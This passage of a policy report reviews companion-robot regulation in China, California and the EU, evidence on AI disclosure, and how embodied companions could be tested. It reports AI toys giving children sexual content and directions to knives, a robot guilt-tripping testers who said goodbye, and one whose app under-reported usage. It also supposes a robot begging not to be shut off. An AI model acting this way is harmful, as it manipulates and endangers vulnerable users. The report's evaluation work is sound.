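App stores have to check that a companion app has completed its assessment before they list it. Software that comes installed on a robot avoids this check because nobody downloads it. UBTech's phone app would still go through a store, but a robot without a companion app might reach homes without any outside review. 段 and colleagues suggest that companion robots may also need an expert ethics review under separate rules on AI that strongly affects people's emotions.

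The fines are small. A serious violation, or a refusal to correct one, can cost between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, which is about 30,000 yuan more than the price of one U1 Pro and less than a quarter of the price of an Ultra. Yongda's order for 400 Pros would be worth about 68 million yuan at list price, so the top fine is

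200,000 / 67,920,000 ≈ 0.3%

of that single sale. Other laws can impose more. The maximum under China's data protection law is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service. That is a much stronger threat to the company, but it would punish owners too, because their robots might stop talking.

### California: a companion robot counts as a chatbot

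California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates "companion chatbots". *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines these as AI systems that use natural language, respond in a humanlike way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition doesn't require a screen, so it would cover a U1 or Moxie. PARO falls outside it because it only makes seal noises.

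The law exempts some stand-alone voice devices, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir emotions. ZwillGen, a law firm, gives smart speakers as the example and concludes that the law reaches any system capable of serving social or emotional needs. A companion robot could hardly claim the exemption, because it is sold to sustain a relationship and stir emotions. A U1 used only for customer service would be exempt, as it would be in China.

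Operators must always tell users they know are minors that they are dealing with an AI. They must tell other users only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. A visitor who sees a U1 sitting in a dim room might be misled, so the law may require a notice. An adult who bought the robot and charges it every night knows it isn't human, so the maker may never have to notify the owner, who is the person most likely to become attached to it.

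Singer and Sheehan compare China's two-hour reminder with California's three-hour one, but SB 243 requires California's reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. A company that sells only to adults may not know that a customer's daughter talks to the robot. SB 243 also requires operators to have a procedure for suicidal users of any age. If the robot counts as a companion, this requirement partly answers Schmidmaier and Mayer's worry about people confiding in a robot built for other work.

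Enforcement relies mainly on lawsuits. Someone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 child-safety laws, two of which are directly relevant to companion robots. SB 1119 limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It amends the section of SB 243 that contains the notice and reminder duties (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*), so the 2025 wording for minors is no longer the latest version.

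The other law, SB 867, bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a companion chatbot. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and expires four years later. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Moxie would probably count, even though its maker called it a "living character" rather than a toy. The ban does not apply to families that already own one.

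SB 867 is the clearest example of a law that sets stricter rules for a companion because it has a body. A company may still offer a ten-year-old a companion on a tablet, within the limits of SB 1119, but may not sell the same character inside a teddy bear. Senator Steve Padilla's office described the ban as a way to give lawmakers time to write safety rules before a new class of product reaches children. The ban is a precaution, since the evidence doesn't show that a talking bear creates more dependence than a talking app. However, young children can use a bear without being able to read or open an account.

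In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, Reason Foundation objected that the ban only postpones the problem and that an earlier definition, covering children under 18, could include tutoring tools. Lawmakers lowered the age to 16 but kept the broad reference to play. The objection about postponement still stands, because the law neither funds nor requires research to help legislators decide what to do in 2031.

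### The European Union: one notice and a rule about stress

Since 2 August 2026, the date Duball gives in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and the article doesn't require it to be repeated. Providers don't have to give notice where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is AI. As in California, this exception probably means that the maker doesn't have to tell a robot's owner but sometimes has to tell a guest.

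A robot's sensors may trigger a second duty under Article 50, which also requires notice when a system recognises emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. This covers a U1 that reads expressions, but not a text chatbot that infers sadness from typed words. The duty rests on whoever uses the system professionally, so a care home would have to tell its residents, but a family would not have to tell its babysitter.

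The EU AI Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, in force since February 2025, could also apply to a companion robot that pressures a lonely owner. They cover only practices that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, which is difficult to prove when a bond builds up slowly.

Unlike chatbot laws, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires makers to account for "psychological stress" as well as injury in their designs, including stress caused by interacting with a machine in a shared space. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or facial expressions, and communicate what it is about to do.

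These provisions suit people who work beside robot arms better than people who live with companion robots. They deal with machines that frighten or exhaust people, but an owner who is too attached to a robot may feel no stress until it breaks. The provisions could still help a visitor unnerved by a humanoid's stare. The Regulation also may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a manufacturer could argue that its robot is one.

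| Rule | Applies from | Would it cover a U1 in an adult's home? | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | Yes | Up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| California's SB 867 | 1 January 2027 | No, because it isn't made for children's play | The same damages |
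| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but the AI notice may be unnecessary | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Uncertain | Set by each member state |

The EU has moved more slowly than California on rules for children. Its new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, will require makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health but does not ban chatbots in toys.

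### What robot safety standards add

ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots published in 2014, is mostly about physical hazards such as collisions, falls, batteries and heat. It also includes mental stress among the hazards and covers harm from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions. Such decisions matter for deference because a robot that fetches the wrong medicine can harm a person who trusts it. The standard does not treat emotional dependence as a hazard.

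ISO 13482 also fits companion robots poorly. It covers robots that travel around to serve people, robots that physically assist them and robots that carry them. NEO belongs in the first group, but a U1 Pro stands in one place and does no chores, so it doesn't clearly belong in any. The standard also excludes robot toys. A manufacturer could therefore meet ISO 13482 and still have no evidence about whether it is safe for people to become attached to its robot.

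### Does disclosure work?

段 and colleagues claim that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent on a machine when they clearly know it is a machine. They cite no evidence, and the behaviour of robot owners is evidence against the claim. The families who bought Moxie knew it was a robot, and so did the people who held funerals for Aibo robot dogs.

Disclosure can have a large effect when it corrects a false belief. Luo and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company who received sales calls from a person or a voice bot. The bot sold as well as skilled employees when it didn't identify itself, but purchases fell by about 80% when it said at the start that it was a bot. Those customers would otherwise have assumed they were talking to a person, whereas the owner of a robot already knows it is a machine.

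In an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2018), 98 people talked to a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. A person wrote the replies in both cases, so only the label differed. Talking about their feelings helped people about equally with either label. Telling people they are talking to a machine may therefore not reduce the emotional benefit that could lead to attachment.

The most relevant experiment used a robot. Van Straten and colleagues (2020) had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with NAO. For some of the children, the robot was open about its lack of human feelings, self-awareness and understanding of others. These children saw it as less humanlike and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. With 72 children in each group, the smallest difference the experiment had a good chance of detecting was

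d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/72) ≈ 0.47

so it could have missed a small effect on closeness. The result still suggests that disclosure may do more to reduce deference than attachment, whereas lawmakers mostly prescribe it as protection against dependence. It also concerns what the robot lacks, which is more informative than the bare statement that it is an AI.

Evidence on repeated reminders is weaker still. Online gambling offers a comparison, because operators have long interrupted people who play for too long. Auer and Griffiths (2015) analysed a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. A simple message led about 0.7% of players to stop, and a more informative one about 1.4%. The study compared two periods instead of assigning messages at random, and playing a slot machine differs from having a conversation. Still, the results give little reason to expect much from a reminder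 every two hours.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human might even do harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*) argue that many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so a reminder doesn't remove the reason for the attachment. It may also add to an isolated person's distress by stressing that their closest companion can never share their world. They warn that, in the worst case, a suicidal user may want to leave this world to join the chatbot. They present an argument, not experimental results, so the paper doesn't show how often reminders hurt people or whether they help others more.

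The effect of reminding owners that a robot is a machine also depends on whether the robot says it. If a U1 leans in and softly says "Remember, I'm only a machine", its owner may find that endearing. A neutral message on the owner's phone would give the same information without the intimacy. For people in distress, a reminder that names a friend to call may be more useful than a reminder that the robot is a machine.

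A single notice is still worth having, although it can't do as much as lawmakers expect. It is easy to give and helps people who really are mistaken, such as visitors, callers or someone with dementia who has forgotten.

### What a robot has to disclose that a chatbot doesn't

An owner who knows that a robot is a machine may still not know who is controlling it. When a 1X employee guides NEO through a chore, the standard notice that the user is dealing with an AI becomes false or incomplete. The rules in China, California and the EU all aim to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, but the AI notices they require don't reveal when a person is controlling the robot. Data protection law may require a company to tell customers that employees can see into their homes, but a privacy policy doesn't tell them when an employee is doing so.

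Owners might not feel differently about a robot if they knew a person was operating it. In a second experiment, Van Straten and colleagues studied 168 children aged seven to ten. Those who learned that a person was operating NAO saw the robot as less autonomous and less humanlike, but felt no less close to it and trusted it no less. Privacy is the stronger reason to disclose an operator, because people who are happy to undress in front of a robot may not want an employee watching through its cameras.

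Owners and guests also can't see for themselves whether a robot is recording. 段 and colleagues point out that Chinese law has no practical guidance for devices that are always present and always sensing. The EU's Data Act goes further by requiring sellers of connected products to tell buyers what data the product generates, whether it does so continuously, and where it stores the data. A guest doesn't get this information and would need a visible light or a spoken answer to "Are you recording?"

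Buyers also need to know what will still work if the maker closes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring makers to tell them. From December 2027, makers of connected products must state at the time of purchase when security support will end and, if they can, warn users before going out of business. But a robot with five years of promised security support could still stop talking in its second year if its conversation servers closed.

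A label on the box could cover this in two sentences, one listing what the robot can do without the company's servers and the other saying whether the owner can keep the robot's memories and move them elsewhere. Both would have helped Moxie's buyers. Even though a company can't promise to stay in business, it can write the first sentence by testing the robot with the internet disconnected.

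## How an embodied companion could be evaluated

Disconnecting a robot from the internet shows what it can do on its own, but not whether its owners come to depend on it or follow its bad advice. No test of either seems to exist for the humanoids now on sale, but consumer groups have started testing AI toys, which are also physical products that talk.

### How PIRG tests AI toys

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for under $200 each. One couldn't hold an internet connection long enough to test. The testers asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult topics, and said they had to leave. They asked the same questions early in a conversation and again later in conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

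| Toy | Dangerous objects | Adult topics in long conversations | When the tester wanted to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave explicit sexual detail | Let the tester go |
| Grok, a stuffed rocket | Said where to find plastic bags | Kept to its limits | Sometimes proposed another game |
| Miko 3, a small wheeled robot | Said where to find plastic bags and matches | Forgot earlier remarks, so the topic could not build up | Sometimes objected |

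Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had by far the worst content. When a tester raised one sexual topic, the bear introduced others, including role-play between teachers and students. But it was the only one of the three that never discouraged a tester from leaving. Miko usually referred adult questions to a grown-up, yet it told one tester that it would feel "very sad" without them. When a tester said goodbye in another conversation, it made a scared expression, put its hands to its face and rocked from side to side. Certifying safety on content alone would have favoured Miko over Kumma and missed how Miko responded to testers leaving.

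Miko's scared face is almost the only physical behaviour in the results. The testers concentrated on speech, privacy and parental controls, and did not study touch, or use over several months. No children took part, though developmental psychologists advised on the method. The toys' answers to the same question varied, and Murray and colleagues don't give failure rates, so the results show what each toy can do but not how often.

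Testing the finished product revealed faults that testing the language model alone would have missed. Miko sometimes misheard its name as "CS GO", the abbreviation of a violent video game, and began talking about the game to a user whose age was set to five. The testers also paid for a subscription that was advertised as including time limits, but when they set a limit of 30 minutes a day, the robot kept running past it.

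### Whether the makers fixed the faults

OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear, for violating its policies. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys and, according to Combs (2025), changed the bear after an internal safety audit.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and that this time FoloToy's Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. A plastic bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although the company had promised a "rigorous" review after the first. A $120 panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives. A second round of tests was needed to show that FoloToy's changes had worked and Alilo's had not.

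In early December 2026, Amazon removed many of these toys. Brands now need advance approval to sell AI toys there and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). The campaign group Fairplay says it is unclear how the approvals will work. AI companions marketed to adults remained on sale, so this kind of retailer rule would not affect a robot like the U1.

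Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers three toys including Miko 3, lists attachment among the risks. The toys agreed when told "I think you're my best friend", according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026). This shows that the toys encourage attachment, but not that any child became attached. In Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, complains that nobody has tested such toys with children in a realistic way, and tests by adults can't substitute for that.

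### What text benchmarks measure

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the results, so it is cheaper and easier to repeat than a consumer group's test. INTIMA, which Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published in 2025, measures how a model responds to emotional messages, using 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours that people show towards AI companions. A second language model judges whether each reply reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. For example, if a user writes that nobody else understands them, promising to always be there reinforces companionship, while suggesting they call a friend maintains a boundary. Kaffee and colleagues found that replies reinforcing companionship were much more common than replies maintaining boundaries in every model they tested.

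INTIMA scores one reply at a time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations do the same, and so miss risks that build up over many replies. One comforting reply may be harmless, but a hundred might lead someone to stop calling their friends.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, addressed part of this problem by having one language model play the user in a longer conversation with another. They counted how often 14 humanlike behaviours occurred, such as expressing feelings or trying to build a relationship, and found that most of them first appeared only after several turns. They then had 1,101 people talk to a chatbot that showed either many or few of these behaviours, and people saw the chatbot that showed many as more human. The counts therefore help predict how human a chatbot seems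 to real users, but not necessarily how much they depend on it.

A laboratory could run both benchmarks through a robot's microphone and speaker, which would also catch errors like Miko's. But a transcript doesn't record whether the robot moved closer, held the user's hand or stood in front of the door. Testers would need to film each goodbye and score the robot's movements separately from its words, as researchers did with the residents who held PARO.

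### What robot benchmarks measure

Robot benchmarks cover physical actions, but mostly to prevent injuries. ASIMOV, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model that controls a robot can recognise dangerous or undesirable actions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built it partly from images of real scenes and hospital records of injuries (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). A robot that begs its owner not to switch it off could still get a perfect score, because begging doesn't cause an injury.

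Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, test when a robot should refuse an order. In their simulation, a robot receives commands of uncertain risk, such as to lift a crate too heavy for it. It can comply, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or propose something safer. Blocking high-risk actions in the software eliminated unsafe compliance, and explaining refusals helped maintain trust. Some other safety methods made the robot too cautious.

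The simulated person has a level of trust, which changes after every step:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + (gain if the outcome was safe) − (loss if harm occurred) + (gain if the robot explained a refusal)

Here λ is the rate at which trust fades. The scoring penalises trust that is too high as well as too low, so the benchmark takes some account of overtrust. But the simulated person is an equation that Kuzmenko and Shvai fitted to people's ratings of written scenes. The equation has no term for the robot's body, and the simulated person never has to decide whether to follow the robot's advice. The benchmark measures how well a robot handles human orders. It does not measure deference, which is about how people respond to a robot's orders.

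| Test | What it examines | Real users? | Attachment | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRG's toy tests | Finished toys | No | Only how toys respond to goodbyes | No |
| INTIMA | Single text replies | No | Only whether replies encourage it | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Longer text conversations | In a follow-up study | Only how human the chatbot seems | No |
| ASIMOV | Dangerous robot actions | No | No | No |
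| Kuzmenko and Shvai | A simulated robot's refusals | Only to rate written scenes | No | Only simulated trust |

Academic studies of robots that use language models include real users, but their results are hard to combine. Wang and colleagues reviewed 86 such studies and found that set-ups, methods and measures varied widely. A shared way to decide whether someone has bonded with a robot would make the results easier to combine.

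### Testing for a bond

Khan and Blagrove propose four questions about a person and a robot, each of which researchers can answer by experiment. The answers are used to classify the tie as an attachment, an "affective social bond" or no relationship, with three intermediate categories for incomplete evidence.

An affective social bond has two requirements. The first is selectivity, meaning the person prefers this partner to a similar alternative. Hours of use can't establish this preference. Infants, for example, don't reliably choose the person who does most of their routine care. The second is regulation, meaning the partner measurably affects the person's body, such as by reducing their response to stress. An attachment must also meet Ainsworth's test of seeking safety with the partner under threat. Threat includes tiredness, pain and illness, so a lonely owner who turns to a robot at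 three in the morning could provide relevant evidence.

To test selectivity, researchers could offer owners a choice between their own robot and another that works equally well and has a copy of their practical information, such as shopping lists and appointments. Without that copy, owners might keep the old robot just to avoid setting up a new one. To test regulation, researchers could give owners a mildly stressful task, such as preparing a speech, and compare their heart rates beside their own robot and beside an unfamiliar one.

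The procedure is stricter than a questionnaire about fondness, but it would be a poor safety test on its own. Someone could depend on a robot in a harmful way without meeting every criterion, and a genuine attachment might do them good. The procedure would be most useful alongside measures of distress and lost contact with other people.

### A trial with five versions of one companion

To find out what a body adds, researchers could randomly assign people to live for 12 weeks with one of five versions of the same companion: text on a phone, voice on a phone, an avatar on a screen, a non-humanoid robot, or a humanoid. All five would use the same language model, personality and memory, and the researchers would not update the model during the trial.

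The avatar should be an animated picture of the non-humanoid robot, so that moving from the screen to that robot adds a physical presence without changing the character's appearance. The two robots should be about the same size, and either both or neither should touch people. If only the humanoid gave hugs, the trial could not separate the effect of its shape from the effect of touch.

The researchers would measure dependence monthly, using the companionship half of the LLM-D12 and the separation-distress questions from the trial of warm and cold chatbots. They should also record how much time people spend with friends, since emotional dependence includes displacing other relationships.

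In the last week, every version of the companion would give some wrong advice in the same words. If the advice concerned quiz questions that people had already answered correctly and confidently, the results could be compared with the 48% who abandoned such answers for a text adviser. A household test could be more realistic. For example, the companion might say that a courier will collect a parcel on Tuesday when a printed sheet on the fridge lists Wednesday. Following this advice would do the participant little harm, and everyone would have a fair chance to notice the mistake by reading the sheet.

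Finally, the researchers would take the companion away for four weeks and ask people each week how much they missed it. At the end, people could choose to get their own companion back, get a different one, or have none. The text users would need the same choice between characters, because people who grieve over a chatbot also grieve for a particular character.

### How many people it would need

For a comparison of averages between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

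n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| True difference | People in each group | People in all five groups |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 (medium) | 64 | 320 |
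| d = 0.2 (small) | About 400 | About 2,000 |
| d = 0.14 (r = 0.07) | About 800 | About 4,000 |

The last row matches the average effect of a robot's physical presence on how much people accepted it. If having a body affected dependence just as little, a trial with 2,000 people would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

Four hundred people in each group would also be about enough to detect a rise from 48% to 58% in the share who follow wrong advice. Rarer outcomes would require slightly more people. If 5% of text users and 10% of humanoid users met the criteria for a bond, researchers would need about 430 in each group to detect the difference.

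These figures are for one comparison. Testing all four steps from text to humanoid increases the chance of at least one false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by four, which raises the requirement for d = 0.2 from about 400 people in each group to about 560. If a fifth of participants dropped out, researchers would have to recruit 700 for each group to finish with 560.

The same formula shows why the USC study, which compared 14 robot users with 12 chatbot users, could say so little about small effects. Groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

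d ≈ 2.8 × √(1/14 + 1/12) ≈ 1.1

If the true difference were 0.2, such a study would detect it only about 8% of the time. The observed difference would have to be about 0.8 to count as significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect at least fourfold. Small studies are useful for finding out whether a robot works in people's homes and which questions to ask, but they can't show that its effect on dependence is negligible.

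### Cost and ethics

Humanoids would be the main expense. Four hundred U1 Pros would cost about $10 million at list price. Lending 50 robots to eight successive groups for 12 weeks each would reach the same number of people for about $1.25 million. However, the trial would last almost two years, and the language model would be out of date by the end. Participants in the other groups would have to start at the same times as the humanoid users, since loneliness may vary with the seasons.

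Unequal groups would save more. For a comparison between the humanoid and text, 250 people with humanoids and 1,000 with phones give the same precision as 400 with each:

1/250 + 1/1,000 = 1/400 + 1/400

Phones are cheap, and a non-humanoid robot can be too, since Blossom costs about $450 to build.

The ethical problems are harder to solve, because the trial might cause the harm it is meant to measure. Researchers would have to tell people at the start that the companion will be taken away, although this warning might stop some of them from becoming attached. A temporary removal is kinder than a permanent one, and anyone in serious distress should get the companion back early. The planted advice must never concern medicine, money or safety, and the researchers should explain the deception as soon as that part of the trial ends. The explanation might reduce people's affection for the companion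 just before they lose it, but every group would receive it.

Excluding people with severe depression, as the USC researchers did, would again leave out buyers who may be especially vulnerable. A reasonable compromise would be to start with people at low risk and admit others, under closer clinical supervision, only if early results showed no serious harm. Children would need a separate trial, because a four-year-old can't understand a warning that the trial will end in 12 weeks.

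### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers can quickly recruit hundreds of people for a video or virtual-reality study. Video is good for comparing scripts, such as two ways of reminding someone to take a pill, but it measures what people say they would do. Virtual reality lets researchers vary a robot's height, face or gaze while keeping everything else the same, and it may reproduce some of the feeling of sharing a room with the robot. Neither method can show what happens when someone loses a robot after living with it for three months. As with the simulated evacuations, researchers should check a sample of the virtual results against a physical robot.

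Testing with simulated users is even cheaper. A company could run thousands of artificial conversations to find robot personalities that cling or flatter, and reject them before anyone takes the robot home. This would be a sensible first filter, but simulated users don't get lonely, so a robot that passes may still cause dependence in a lonely person.

Another way to save money is to give each participant the phone version first and the robot later, so that everyone serves as their own comparison. This works well for measuring preferences but badly for measuring attachment, because people might carry a bond they formed with the phone version over to the robot. Half of them could start with the robot, but those people would experience the loss of the robot before the phone stage began.

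### What a regulator could require

A regulator could require a short test of each product and a long trial of each new type, because requiring a trial with 2,000 people for every new robot would be unreasonable. Manufacturers could pay for the long trials together. For example, the first lifelike humanoid that hugs people would need a long trial, but a later model that differed only in hairstyle would need just the short test.

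The short test should use the finished product and include at least an hour of continuous conversation. Testers would ask for dangerous advice, say goodbye, try to switch the robot off and refuse its touch, while recording its movements as well as its words. They would repeat each test often enough to estimate a failure rate. Even 100 attempts without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than about 3% of the time. Testers should also check that advertised controls work, because Miko's time limit didn't work.

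For the long trial, the regulator should set in advance the largest acceptable increase over a chatbot. The limit could be six points out of 100 on separation distress, which was the effect of a warm chatbot compared with a cold one. The company would pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the robot's extra effect fell below that limit. A small study would fail because its interval would be too wide. The regulator should not accept "no significant difference from a chatbot" as proof of safety, because that would reward companies for running small studies, which rarely find significant differences.

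Approval before sale can't cover later software changes. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November "may change by February". The regulator could require the short test again whenever a company replaces the language model, changes the personality or adds a new kind of touch. It should also buy some robots anonymously from shops, so companies can't prepare special units for the test.

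China's safety assessment covers hours of use, but these figures may be inaccurate after the sale. PIRG found that Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use for a week in which testers had used the robot for over an hour. Conversations would reveal more than hours of use. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available language models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 signs of emotional overreliance in chats. They recommend responding to signs that recur or build up, because no single sign reliably indicated harm. On a home robot, this software should run locally, operate only with the owner's permission, and ignore guests. It would still need testing on speech, since Nguyen and colleagues developed it on typed conversations.

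Transcripts also reveal little about an owner who sits with the robot every evening but rarely speaks to it. A regulator could require large manufacturers to fund an independent survey that invites a random sample of buyers on the day of delivery and contacts them again after three months, after a year and after any shutdown. The survey should cover friends, sleep and bad advice as well as affection for the robot, and it should continue to include people who sell the robot or put it away.
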